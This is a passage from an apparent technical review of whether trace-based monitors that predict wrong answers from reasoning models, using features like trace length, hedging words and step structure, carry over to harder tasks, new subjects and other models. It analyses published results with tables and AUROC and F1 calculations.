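| Correct answers flagged | 23% | 60% | 60% | 89% |

If all traces get longer by the same amount, the direction and the ranking transfer perfectly, but the monitor now flags most of the correct answers. AUROC gives no sign of this. With mean lengths m_c for correct traces and m_w for wrong ones, and a standard deviation of s,

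AUROC = Φ( (m_w − m_c) / (s√2) )

so it depends on the gap between the means and not on where they lie relative to the cutoff.

In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), trace length grew linearly with difficulty on two sets of deduction problems and more slowly on a third. Devic and colleagues found that on DeepMath, even correct traces were longer for harder problems.

A user without an answer key can partly correct a drifting threshold, for example by flagging the longest 30% of the new traces instead of everything over 5,500 tokens. The best share to flag still depends on how many of the new answers are wrong, which the user doesn't know. Changing the cutoff won't help if longer traces are no longer more likely to be wrong.

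### Tasks built from one, two or three programs

Fang and colleagues made harder tasks by chaining problems from existing benchmarks. They joined two programs into f₂(f₁(x)) when the output of the first had the right type to be the input of the second. An original problem is level 1, a chain of two is level 2 and a chain of three is level 3. Running the chained programs gives the right answer, so the method needs no new answer keys.

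In one example, f₁ returns "space" if a text contains only whitespace and "no" otherwise. The function f₂ replaces each letter from a to d with the next one in the alphabet and then counts how often each character occurs. If the input is a single space, f₁ returns "space", which f₂ changes to "spbde". All five characters are different, so the answer is [1, 1, 1, 1, 1].

The tasks came from CRUXEval (predicting a function's output), SAFIM (filling in missing code) and CodeLingua (translating code between programming languages). DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B attempted the tasks at all three levels.

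For each model and benchmark, the researchers fitted a random forest on 80% of the level-1 traces. They then tested it on the other 20% and on the traces from levels 2 and 3. The training set contained no traces from chained tasks, although a chained task could include a program that also appeared in the training set.

### Accuracy beside the base rate

The table compares the accuracy of these forests with the accuracy of always guessing the commoner outcome, calculated from the models' solve rates.

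| Benchmark and model | Forest, level 1 | Forest, level 2 | Forest, level 3 | Commoner outcome, level 1 | Commoner outcome, level 2 | Commoner outcome, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, R1 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CRUXEval, QwQ | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| SAFIM, R1 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| SAFIM, QwQ | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
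| CodeLingua, R1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| CodeLingua, QwQ | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The calculation assumes that the test sets had the natural mix of right and wrong answers. For CodeLingua, it also gives equal weight to the three kinds of translation: Java to C, Python to C, and Java to Fortran.

The forest did better than the constant guess in five of the 12 results for levels 2 and 3, worse in six and the same in one. Its largest lead was 15 points, on QwQ's CodeLingua answers at level 2, and its largest deficit was 20 points, on QwQ's SAFIM answers at level 3. On DeepSeek-R1's CRUXEval answers, it was already behind on the easier level 1 tasks.

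The constant guess has an unfair advantage, though, because it depends on knowing that most level-2 answers were wrong. Someone who had seen only level 1 of SAFIM, where DeepSeek-R1 was usually right, would have guessed "right" every time and scored 17% at level 2. The forest scored 83%, so it must have flagged at least 66% of the level-2 answers as wrong, compared with at most 52% at level 1. Its features evidently reflected the greater difficulty.

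That still doesn't show that the forest could separate right from wrong answers within level 2. A monitor that flags 84% of wrong answers and 23% of correct ones at both levels would score 79% at level 1 and 83% at level 2, as the forest did. But a monitor that flags every answer at level 2 would also score 83% there, without separating right from wrong answers at all. Stable accuracy alone is therefore not evidence of transfer, and Fang and colleagues report only accuracy for the forests fitted on level 1.

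When nearly all the answers are wrong, a monitor's accuracy is roughly the share of errors it catches. Only 9% of QwQ's SAFIM answers at level 3 were correct, so the forest's accuracy of 71% means that it flagged between 68% and 78% of the wrong ones. It could have flagged any share of the correct ones, from none to all.

### A feature of the task, not the trace

Fang and colleagues suggest that the small rise in accuracy on DeepSeek-R1's CodeLingua answers, from 73% to 76%, means that the signals learned at level 1 become more distinct on harder tasks. But the forest's third most important feature for this model, "is_fortran", with 6.55% of the total importance, describes the task, not the trace.

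Based on the published solve rates, a rule that flagged every translation into Fortran and nothing else would be 73%, 75% and 76% accurate on DeepSeek-R1's answers at the three levels, the same as the forest. The rule's accuracy rises because the model's success rate on Fortran fell from 58% to 48%, while its success rate on C stayed high. On QwQ's answers, the rule would score 69%, 68% and 63%, compared with 68%, 68% and 65% for the forest.

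The match doesn't prove that the forest used this rule. The forest had dozens of other features to use. Also, most of DeepSeek-R1's Fortran translations at level 1 were right, so a forest would normally learn to flag them all as wrong only if the fitting gave extra weight to wrong answers. But a monitor could reach these accuracies without any information from the trace, so the CodeLingua results are poor evidence that a structural signal transfers. Comparing right and wrong answers within each target language would be a better test.

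### Does harder training data help?

Fang and colleagues conclude that adding traces from levels 2 and 3 to the training data brings no substantial gain. They fitted another forest on 15% of the traces from every level of all three benchmarks and tested it on the rest. The table gives its accuracy at level 3.

| Benchmark and model | Fitted on level 1 | Fitted on all levels | Commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
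| CRUXEval, R1 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| CRUXEval, QwQ | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| SAFIM, R1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| SAFIM, QwQ | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| CodeLingua, R1 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| CodeLingua, QwQ | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.63 |

The conclusion is right for DeepSeek-R1 on SAFIM and CodeLingua but not in general. Accuracy rose by 23 points for QwQ on CodeLingua, 17 for QwQ on SAFIM and 14 for DeepSeek-R1 on CRUXEval. The average gain was about nine points at level 3 and four at level 2.

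The forests differed in more than the difficulty of their training data. The pooled forest's data also included other benchmarks and had only 120 level-1 traces (15% of CRUXEval's 800 problems), while the forest fitted on level 1 had 640. This may be why the pooled forest was only 82% accurate on QwQ's level-1 answers, compared with 89% for the level-1 forest.

Fang and colleagues treat the pooled forest as an upper limit on how well a monitor could do, but sometimes it had learned little more than to predict the more common outcome. For example, on DeepSeek-R1's easiest CRUXEval problems, it was 94% accurate but had an F1 score of 0.00 for wrong answers.

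At SAFIM level 3, the pooled forest made the opposite mistake and flagged almost everything. If E is the share of all answers that a monitor misclassifies, and T is the share that it correctly puts in a given class, the F1 score for that class is

F1 = 2T / (2T + E), so T = F1 × E / (2(1 − F1))

For DeepSeek-R1, the forest misclassified 19% of answers and had an F1 score of 0.07 for correct answers, which implies that the correct answers it recognized made up about 0.7% of all answers. Since 16% of all answers were correct, it recognized only about 4% of them. The forest fitted on level 1 had the same accuracy of 81%, but matching such a weak forest doesn't show that it transferred well.

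The same calculation gives a much better result for QwQ at SAFIM level 3. The pooled forest flagged about 91% of the wrong answers and left 57% of the correct ones unflagged. Its accuracy of 88% was below the 91% for always guessing "wrong", but it distinguished many of the correct answers from the wrong ones.

The largest gain, on QwQ's CodeLingua answers, also reflects more than the base rate. The F1 score was 0.88 for both outcomes, which is possible only if no more than about 58% of the test answers were wrong. The 63% calculated from the solve rates is slightly higher, so the three kinds of translation probably didn't have equal weight in this test set. The forest was far more accurate than a constant guess at either percentage.

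### What happened to length

When Fang and colleagues gave the forest only their nine length features, its accuracy often fell sharply on the harder tasks. For QwQ's SAFIM answers, the forest was much less accurate with these features than with the full set at levels 2 and 3. For QwQ's CRUXEval answers, this gap widened as the tasks got harder.

The SAFIM result can't be explained by chained tasks having longer traces, which would cause a cutoff learned at level 1 to flag too many answers. At level 2, 87% of QwQ's answers were wrong, so a monitor that flagged everything would have been 87% accurate. The forest with all the features was 74% accurate, and the length-only forest was well below that, so the length-only forest must have missed at least 15% of the wrong answers. Many of the failures on chained tasks apparently had lengths typical of correct answers at level 1.

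A feature can therefore be very useful at the difficulty level used for fitting and still transfer badly. Two measures of total length accounted for 19% of feature importance in the SAFIM forest for DeepSeek-R1 and 23% in the forest for QwQ. These figures show how much each forest relied on the two features, not whether the features' relation to wrong answers will hold on harder tasks.

Some of the failures on chained SAFIM tasks were repetitive loops that used up the token limit. These are easy to detect at any difficulty level, so a monitor could catch many of them without being able to recognize an ordinary mistake.

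### A drifting cutoff for words of doubt

*Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example of a drifting threshold. It uses traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks. The models solved about 70% of the competition-level math problems in Omni-MATH, but only about 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which contains expert questions from many subjects.

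The researchers looked for words that appeared more often in wrong answers on both benchmarks, such as "guess", "stuck" and "complexity". They fitted a small neural network on 25 of these words and tested it on equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Fitted on | Tested on | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | Omni-MATH | 69% | 33% |
| Omni-MATH | HLE | 81% | 57% |
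| HLE | HLE | 57% | 34% |
| HLE | Omni-MATH | 47% | 24% |

The monitor fitted on Omni-MATH, the easier benchmark, flagged a larger share of both correct and wrong answers on HLE, including over half of the correct ones. The monitor fitted on HLE flagged a smaller share of both on Omni-MATH. We would expect this if models express more doubt on hard questions whether or not they answer correctly. Hedging fits this pattern, since it appeared in about 10% of the median trace's sentences on Omni-MATH and about 20% on HLE.

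The ranking transferred better to the harder questions. For a monitor that gives only two scores, the AUROC is (1 + r − q)/2, where r is the share of wrong answers flagged and q is the share of correct answers flagged. On HLE, the AUROC is 0.62 for the monitor fitted on Omni-MATH and 0.61 for the one fitted on HLE. Fitting on the easier questions did not measurably worsen the ranking, though both monitors separated wrong answers from correct ones only weakly.

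A flag from the Omni-MATH monitor would add little on HLE. About 94% of flagged answers would be wrong, compared with 91% of all answers. An unflagged answer would be right about 19% of the time, which is twice the average but still far too low to trust.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues chose the words using both benchmarks, which makes this test less demanding than it looks. A designer who had only easy questions could not choose words that way. Some of the words may also indicate the topic rather than doubt. "Combination" and "positions" are probably common in discrete mathematics, where both models had their lowest Omni-MATH scores. The HLE figures come from one training run and only 140 test answers, so each percentage could easily be off by ten points.

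Trace length transferred much worse than words did. On Omni-MATH, accuracy fell by 6.2 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 3 for Claude with every additional 1,000 words, but on HLE it had no clear relation to length. Adding length to the 25 words made predictions worse on both the benchmark used for fitting and the other one.

### Is the signal stronger on easy or hard tasks?

Results seem to differ across studies on the difficulty level at which structural signals are strongest. Feng and colleagues repeated their within-question comparison on 50 questions from each of HARP's six difficulty levels and found stronger correlations at the harder levels. Length, the review ratio and the failed-step fraction were most consistently related to correctness at levels 4 to 6.

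Some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces on the easier questions. A monitor fitted only on those questions could therefore learn to flag short traces, and it would then make systematic mistakes on the hard ones. The failed-step fraction was safer because a lower fraction went with correct answers wherever the correlation was significant, regardless of model or difficulty level.

Some of the inconsistency at the easier levels probably comes from having less data. Few easy questions have both right and wrong answers to compare, and level 1 had fewer than 100 usable traces. A correlation of 0.1 gives a p-value of about 0.3 with 100 traces but 0.005 with 800. But the correlations also got stronger with difficulty, so sample size is not the whole explanation.

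*ReasonOps* found the reverse pattern. It divides its seven operators into "committal" ones, which move the argument forward (initiating, grounding, constraining and inferring), and "reflective" ones (qualifying, hypothesizing and backtracking). The feature is the share of committal steps minus the share of reflective steps. It counted a problem as easy if more than two-thirds of the 12 models solved it, and as hard if fewer than a third did.

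| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference, correct traces | +44.2 points | +30.4 points |
| Average difference, wrong traces | +7.5 points | +34.9 points |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.48 |

On easy problems, wrong traces were much more reflective than right ones. On hard problems, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). A monitor fitted on the easy problems would probably set its cutoff near the midpoint of the two averages, at about +26 points. The average wrong trace on a hard problem is above that cutoff, so the monitor would tend not to flag it. This is the opposite of the error on HLE, where the monitor flagged too many traces.

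The mix of models could explain part of this change. Wrong traces come mainly from weaker models on problems that most models solve, and correct traces come mainly from stronger models on problems that few solve. Since the operators can also be used to tell which model wrote a trace, the feature may partly identify the stronger models.

Structure may still be informative on hard problems, despite this result. On these problems, wrong traces had relatively more inferring and less hypothesizing than correct ones, and this difference grew to 6.6 points by the end of the trace. The transformer trained on whole operator sequences also did best on AIME's difficult competition problems. Hard problems may therefore need different features from easy ones, and a monitor fitted only on easy problems can't learn those features.

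*To Think or Not to Think* may help reconcile some of these findings. Accuracy changed with length on questions that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, but changed little on the rest.

The competition questions that Feng and colleagues call hard are often in this middle range for a strong model, and their method excludes questions that a model never solves. The models can't solve most HLE questions, which would explain why Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that length did not predict wrong answers there.

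The curves are flat at the extremes partly because the same change in odds produces a smaller change in accuracy there, though. If a short trace multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.57, then on questions with an average accuracy of 50%, short traces would be right 56% of the time and long ones 44%, a difference of 12 points. With an average accuracy of 90%, they would be right 92% and 88% of the time, a difference of 4 points that would look almost flat on a graph. AUROC for each group of questions would show more clearly whether the signal really disappears.

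In code models, the relationship between step count and success can depend on both the model and the difficulty of the task. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2025) tested six reasoning models on 100 programming tasks from BigCodeBench, 14 of which the benchmark classifies as hard. On the hard tasks, the rank correlation between the number of steps and success was +0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and +0.22 for o3-mini, but −0.52 for QwQ and −0.58 for DeepSeek-R1. On the other 86 tasks, all the correlations were close to zero.

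A monitor fitted on the easier tasks would therefore have learned nothing from step counts. However, the results for the hard tasks are fragile because DeepSeek-R1 solved only two of the 14 and Gemini solved four. The models were also prompted to write their reasoning as numbered steps and averaged only about six per task, so those counts may have little to do with the structure of an ordinary trace.

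### What counts as a harder task?

Whether a monitor transfers to harder tasks also depends on how researchers define difficulty. Human difficulty labels are available before a model attempts a task, but they can be a poor guide to which tasks the model will fail. DeepSeek-R1 solved 66% of the Omni-MATH problems in the third of four difficulty tiers and 67% in the fourth, so a monitor that worked equally well on both tiers would not have been shown to transfer to problems that were harder for the model.

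Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured this mismatch with results from more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. They used the Rasch model from educational testing, which gives each language model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A question is hard in this sense if even capable models tend to get it wrong. Most human measures of difficulty had little or no correlation with β. The number of reasoning steps in the reference solution had a correlation with β of 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH.

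Kordi and colleagues also fine-tuned language models on questions from one narrow range of difficulty and tested them on others. The models did best on neighboring ranges and got worse as the gap in difficulty grew, sometimes falling below their performance before fine-tuning. A structural monitor is a much simpler model, so the result applies only by analogy. It is still a reason to test a monitor at several distances in difficulty from its training data, because success on slightly harder tasks may be weak evidence of success on much harder ones.

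Solve rates measure difficulty for the models themselves, but grouping questions by solve rate also sets the base rate of wrong answers. If "hard" means that a model gets at most 25% of its attempts right, at least 75% of the answers in that group are wrong, and a monitor's accuracy can be high for that reason alone. A user also can't calculate the solve rate for a new question without knowing the right answer.

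Chaining programs avoids both problems, because the level is known in advance and doesn't depend on the model's answers. But a higher level isn't always harder. If a model's failures on the two parts of a chain were independent, its solve rate at level 2 would be the square of its solve rate at level 1. The table compares this prediction with DeepSeek-R1's results in the study by Fang and colleagues.

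| Task | Level 1 | Predicted level 2 | Actual level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval | 94.1% | 88.6% | 79.1% |
| SAFIM | 69.5% | 48.3% | 17.4% |
| CodeLingua, Java to C | 94.0% | 88.4% | 91.6% |
| CodeLingua, Python to C | 82.4% | 67.9% | 86.0% |
| CodeLingua, Java to Fortran | 58.4% | 34.1% | 52.8% |

The model did better on chained Python programs than on single ones, perhaps because the programs whose types match are simpler than average. On SAFIM, its score fell from 69.5% to 17.4%, far below the prediction. The level-2 SAFIM prompt also requires a different kind of answer, with two missing blocks in a structured format called JSON, written so that one program's output feeds into the other. This change of format may partly explain both the fall and any change in the monitor's performance.

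Chaining also changes the shape of a trace directly. If a model solves two problems in a row, and each takes the eight steps of the earlier example about multiples of 3 and 5, the combined trace has 16 steps. A monitor that relies on the number of steps would rate this trace as much more likely to be wrong, even if neither problem was hard. The failed-step fraction would still be 3/8, because 6 of the 16 steps belong to abandoned attempts. Fractions should therefore transfer between levels better than counts, but the forests relied heavily on counts of words, segments and nodes. None of these studies fitted a monitor on the failed-step fraction at one level of difficulty and tested it at another.

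## Does a monitor carry over to other subjects and other models?

A monitor usually keeps some ability to rank answers when the subject or the model changes, but its cutoff often stops working. Some features that were signs of error even become signs of a correct answer. This can happen even if the new tasks are no harder, because typical traces differ between subjects, answer formats and models.

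### New subjects and answer formats

Althoubi used MATH-500 as the home benchmark and tested the same signals on AIME, AMC (another math competition with open-ended answers) and two multiple-choice sets, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The table shows how AUROC changed from MATH-500 to the other four benchmarks taken together.

| Signal | Change in AUROC, worst to best model | Models in which it improved |
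|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.220 to −0.079 | 0 of 8 |
| Agreement among eight attempts | −0.167 to +0.007 | 1 of 8 |
| Probe | −0.211 to +0.152 | 2 of 8 |
| Log-probability | −0.013 to +0.146 | 6 of 8 |

Length had the largest loss in six of the eight models and was within 0.003 of the largest in the other two. Choosing a better cutoff wouldn't recover this loss, because AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff.

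This design can't separate the effect of subject from that of answer format. AIME and AMC have the same subject and format as MATH-500, while GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro mostly change both. Most of the loss probably comes from the latter two benchmarks, since length predicted errors much less well on multiple-choice questions. Lucky guesses can't explain the weak results on MMLU-Pro, where the highest score possible despite guessing is at least 0.98 for every model.

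*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of question format. The researchers trained probes on models' internal signals and grouped seven datasets by format (short-answer, yes-or-no or multiple-choice). The probes did worse on a new dataset with the same format, and worse still when the format also changed.

A cutoff can fail badly between subjects, as Althoubi's figures for Qwen3-8B with reasoning show:

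| Benchmark | Average tokens | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4,896 | 17% |
| MATH-500 | 5,251 | 4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9,458 | 37% |
| AMC | 10,376 | 10% |
| AIME | 16,058 | 28% |

On a mix of math and science questions, a single cutoff on trace length will tend to flag too many math answers and too few science answers. Traces on MMLU-Pro are slightly shorter than on MATH-500, but the answers are wrong about four times as often. AMC traces are longer than GPQA-Diamond traces, but the answers are wrong less than a third as often.

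The gain from combining signals can disappear on benchmarks that weren't used for fitting. Althoubi fitted a weighted sum of six signals on MATH-500: a probe, token entropy, log-probability, length, agreement and a count of hedging words. Averaged over the models, its AUROC was 0.012 higher than that of agreement alone when the comparison included MATH-500. On the four new benchmarks the difference was −0.0003, and the combination did worse than agreement in five of the eight models. Only length and hedging are structural features, so this is weak evidence about combinations of many structural features.

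A signal that captured more detail about how the trace unfolds transferred better between math benchmarks. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrAC*, divided each trace into eight equal parts and averaged the token log-probability and entropy in each. They added 11 summary numbers, such as the slope of each measure over the trace, and fitted a logistic regression. Its average AUROC over five math benchmarks was 0.789 when they fitted and tested it on the same benchmark, and 0.799 when they left the test benchmark out of the fitting.

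The small rise probably reflects the amount of training data, since AIME has only 60 problems and the other four benchmarks have over 2,000. Yu and colleagues describe transfer to subjects other than math as mixed. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar limit for learned predictors of confidence. They worked on new datasets within a subject area but much less well between areas such as factual recall and math.

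### Signals that change direction

If the relationship between a monitor's features and correctness reverses, the monitor flags the answers most likely to be right, which is worse than having no monitor. Althoubi reports one feature that reversed even though the model's parameters stayed the same. In the six-signal combination for Qwen3-8B, the log-probability of the answer had a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on. With the other five signals held constant, a more confidently written answer was therefore more likely to be right with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on.

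The proposed explanation is that a reasoning model settles on an answer before writing it, so the probability of the answer's tokens measures how firmly the trace led to that answer, whether or not it is right. Without a trace, more of the model's uncertainty remains when it writes the answer.

The evidence for this reversal is weaker than it sounds. It appeared only in the 8B model, since both weights were negative at 32B (−0.379 with reasoning and −0.080 without), and Althoubi gives no confidence intervals. A negative weight also doesn't mean that the signal predicts errors when used alone. In a linear regression on two standardized signals, the weight of the first is

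w₁ = (r₁ − r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the signals' correlations with correctness and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Suppose log-probability has a correlation of 0.2 with correctness, agreement has 0.6, and the two have 0.5 with each other. The weight of log-probability is then −0.13, although higher log-probability by itself still goes with correct answers.

Another of Althoubi's results is more direct because it concerns a single signal. For Olmo-3-Think-32B, low entropy over the answer's tokens predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.803 on AIME but 0.389 on MATH-500, where correct answers tended to have higher entropy than wrong ones. Both are sets of open-ended math problems, so a signal can reverse even when the subject, format and model stay the same.

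Structural features can also predict in opposite directions for different subjects or models. In *ReasonOps*, length had a within-problem AUROC of 0.426 on LiveCodeBench when a regression learned its direction from six benchmarks together, and 0.574 when it learned the direction from LiveCodeBench alone. The two figures add up to 1 because one ranking is the reverse of the other. The clearest case between models is the review ratio, which predicted in the opposite direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on math.

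### Which model wrote the trace?

Models write traces in recognizably different ways. *ReasonOps* trained a classifier to identify which of 12 reasoning models wrote a trace, using the frequencies, order and run lengths of its seven operators along with the phrases that open each span. The average AUROC for identifying a model was 0.987. The classifier named the right model 79.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing, and most of its mistakes confused related models. For example, it attributed 41% of R1-Distill-Llama-70B's traces to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The study gives no figure for the operators alone, so the opening phrases may account for much of this accuracy.

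These fingerprints are hard to remove. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) could still detect them in distilled models and in lightly fine-tuned versions of the same model, though altering the wording made detection less reliable.

A monitor fitted on several models can exploit such differences. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time and model B 40%, and each answers the same number of equally hard questions. A monitor that recognizes the author and gives every trace its author's accuracy as a score has a pooled AUROC of

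(0.9 × 0.6 + ½(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6)) / (1.3 × 0.7) = 0.77

The first term counts pairs in which A is right and B is wrong, and the second counts ties between answers from the same model. Within either model, the monitor's AUROC is exactly 0.5. If the user switches to a third model that writes like A but is right only 40% of the time, the monitor will give high scores to nearly all of that model's answers.

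Comparing attempts at the same problem doesn't remove this effect if different models wrote the attempts, as in *ReasonOps*. If each of its 12 models contributes the same number of attempts, at least eleven-twelfths (about 92%) of the correct–wrong pairs for a problem compare different models.

The control is to fit and score a separate monitor for each model, ideally on repeated attempts at the same problems, and then check which features are associated with wrong answers in the same direction in every model. The failed-step fraction has the same direction in all ten of Feng and colleagues' models, but the direction for length sometimes differs.

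*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that two of its categories of reasoning step came later in wrong traces than in correct ones, in both math and competitive programming. On programming problems, one category's average position was 24% of the way through correct traces and 35% of the way through wrong ones. The other's was 30% in correct traces and 41% in wrong ones. Problem difficulty could explain the difference in both subjects.

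### Moving a fitted monitor to a new model

Althoubi fitted the six-signal combination on one family of models and applied it to another, and in most cases it ranked answers almost as well as a combination fitted on the same family. Five of the six transfers had an AUROC between 0.806 and 0.864 on the new benchmarks, compared with 0.819 to 0.870 for same-family combinations. The sixth, fitted on Gemma-3 and applied to Qwen3, had an AUROC of 0.728.

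The probabilities transferred less well than the rankings. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted chance of a correct answer and the share that are actually correct. On Olmo-3 answers, it was 0.097 for the combination fitted on Olmo-3 but 0.343 for the one fitted on Gemma-3. A rule such as "flag anything below 70%" could therefore flag a very different share of answers depending on which combination is used, even though both rank the answers about equally well.

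These figures are probably too high for a structural monitor, because agreement among eight attempts had the largest weight in every model. The score of Yu and colleagues' profile, which uses a single trace, fell from 0.789 to 0.759 when they left the tested model out of the fitting. *ReasonOps* also lists limited transfer between models as a weakness of its operator features.

The information that transfers may be mostly about difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates a model's confidence from a record of its past answers and whether they were right. Using another model's record made the estimates worse. The paper's explanation is that models find the same problems hard but fail in different ways. If that is right, a transferred monitor will be more useful for choosing which questions to check than for choosing among attempts at one question.

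Length cutoffs are a poor choice for a monitor that must carry over to another model, even an equally capable one. In Althoubi's data, Qwen3-32B and Olmo-3-Think-7B both answered 95.9% of MATH-500 attempts correctly, but Olmo's traces averaged 6,105 tokens and Qwen's 4,376. A cutoff fitted on Qwen would therefore probably flag too many of Olmo's correct answers.

### The path of a probe's output

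Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, obtained more encouraging results by tracking an internal probe through the trace. Their method has three steps:

1. They train a probe on a model's activations to recognize mathematical errors, using a separate dataset.
2. They run the probe at every token, which gives a curve of the estimated probability of an error. At each point, the probe uses the strongest activations so far, which makes the curve steadier.
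3. They compute features of the curve, such as its slope, its variance and how often it crosses its own mean, and train a random forest on them to predict wrong answers.

To test transfer to a new subject, the researchers fitted the random forest on six of the seven subject categories in MATH and tested it on the seventh, for each of seven models. The curve features beat a static probe, which gives one score for the whole sequence, in 38 of the 49 combinations of model and held-out subject, with an average gain of 6.3 AUROC points.

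Each of the 49 tests stays within one math dataset and one model. The features gave no gain in transfer between GSM8K and MATH, in either direction, for five of the seven models. The two Gemma models gained 24 and 57 points on GSM8K, but their static probes were the weakest there, with the lowest scoring 0.31. Reversing that probe's output would have raised its score to 0.69, so part of the gain may come from correcting a reversed output.

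The features also worked nearly as well after the first 5% of a trace as at the end, as one would expect if they mostly measured how hard the problem is. The method needs the model's activations, so a customer who receives only text can't use it.

### What a deployer must refit

The results suggest different repairs for different changes:

| What changed | What may still work | What to refit or check |
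|---|---|---|
| Model | The program or model that labels the steps | Word lists, feature directions, weights and cutoff |
| Subject | Word lists and step labels, after a spot check | Feature directions, weights and cutoff |
| Answer format | The step labels | Feature directions, weights and cutoff, with the guessing ceiling in mind |
| Reasoning budget | Features that are shares of the trace | Length and count features, cutoff, and the share of cut-off traces |

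Step labeling seems to transfer more easily than error prediction. In *TRACES*, a step labeler trained on one model's traces also worked on traces from other models, including models trained differently. Similarly, when Chrabąszcz and colleagues moved a detector of harmful responses to a new dataset, they kept their probe and refitted only the lightweight classifier. Refitting raised AUROC for Qwen3-32B from 0.786 to 0.900.

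A monitor that flags traces over 10,000 tokens will never flag anything if the provider lowers the limit on reasoning to 8,000. But a prompt that asks for less reasoning may shorten traces by much less than requested. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that a model's "reasoning effort" setting also changed trace length only modestly. A deployer should therefore measure the new traces instead of scaling the cutoff in proportion to the requested budget.

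Training with a different token limit is closer to changing the model. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* trained models with limits of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and found rank correlations between length and accuracy of −0.36 and −0.44, respectively. *Concise-9B* (2026) compared Qwen3.5-9B with a version that writes shorter traces. When two attempts at a problem disagreed, the shorter one was right 60% of the time for the concise model and 54% for the original, though the margins of error overlap.

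Refitting requires answers that someone has checked. Srey and colleagues trained useful probes on 128 to 256 labeled examples, and adding more helped modestly. A model that is rarely wrong may require more, because each sample will contain few wrong answers. If a deployer checks 200 answers and 20 are wrong, an estimated recall of 70% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

Even the direction of a weak feature can be uncertain with such a sample. For a feature unrelated to correctness, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC with m correct and n wrong answers is approximately

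√( (m + n + 1) / (12mn) )

The standard error of the AUROC for an uninformative feature is 0.07 with 180 correct and 20 wrong answers, so a measured AUROC of 0.60 could easily be chance. With 100 of each, the standard error is 0.04, and the same result would be fairly good evidence that the feature predicts wrong answers in the expected direction.

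## What is gained by acting on a flag?

Acting on a flag helps only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong, and few experiments have measured both. Retrying flagged answers often works on easy tasks but rarely on hard ones. Choosing the attempt with the best structure beats choosing at random, but there is little evidence that it beats a majority vote. Sending flagged answers to a person requires the least from the monitor, but none of the studies discussed here tested this with real reviewers.

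### Retrying a flagged answer

A retry is worthwhile only if another attempt would probably succeed, so a monitor that mainly flags hard problems is a poor guide to when to retry.

Fang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B retry coding tasks that the models had failed. The researchers chose failures where at least one predictive feature of the trace, such as its length, was more than 1.96 standard deviations from the average for correct traces. The table shows how many of these failures the second attempt fixed.

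| Tasks | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, level 1 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 42 of 65 (65%) |
| CRUXEval, level 2 | 11 of 51 (22%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| CRUXEval, level 3 | 10 of 66 (15%) | 28 of 104 (27%) |
| SAFIM, level 1 | 47 of 119 (39%) | 39 of 241 (16%) |
| SAFIM, level 2 | 22 of 106 (21%) | 25 of 397 (6%) |
| SAFIM, level 3 | 13 of 78 (17%) | 13 of 332 (4%) |

The researchers retried only answers they already knew to be wrong. A deployed monitor also flags some correct answers, and a second attempt can replace a right answer with a wrong one. The figures in the table leave out this damage, so they don't show the net gain from using a monitor.

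Even if retrying spoiled no correct answers, overall accuracy would rise only slightly. CRUXEval has 800 problems, so 16 repairs at level 1 would add two percentage points, and ten repairs at level 3 would add about 1.3. DeepSeek-R1 answered roughly 634 of the level-3 tasks correctly. If the rule flagged 5% of those answers, the model would also retry about 32 correct ones, and spoiling a third of them would cancel the ten repairs.

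The cause of the repairs is also unclear. The retry prompt told the model that successful runs tend to be more compact and asked it to reason concisely. Fang and colleagues report no retry without this advice, so the advice may have helped or a fresh attempt may have been enough. They also do not report how often a retry fixed failures that looked normal, so we cannot tell whether flagged failures are easier to fix than others.

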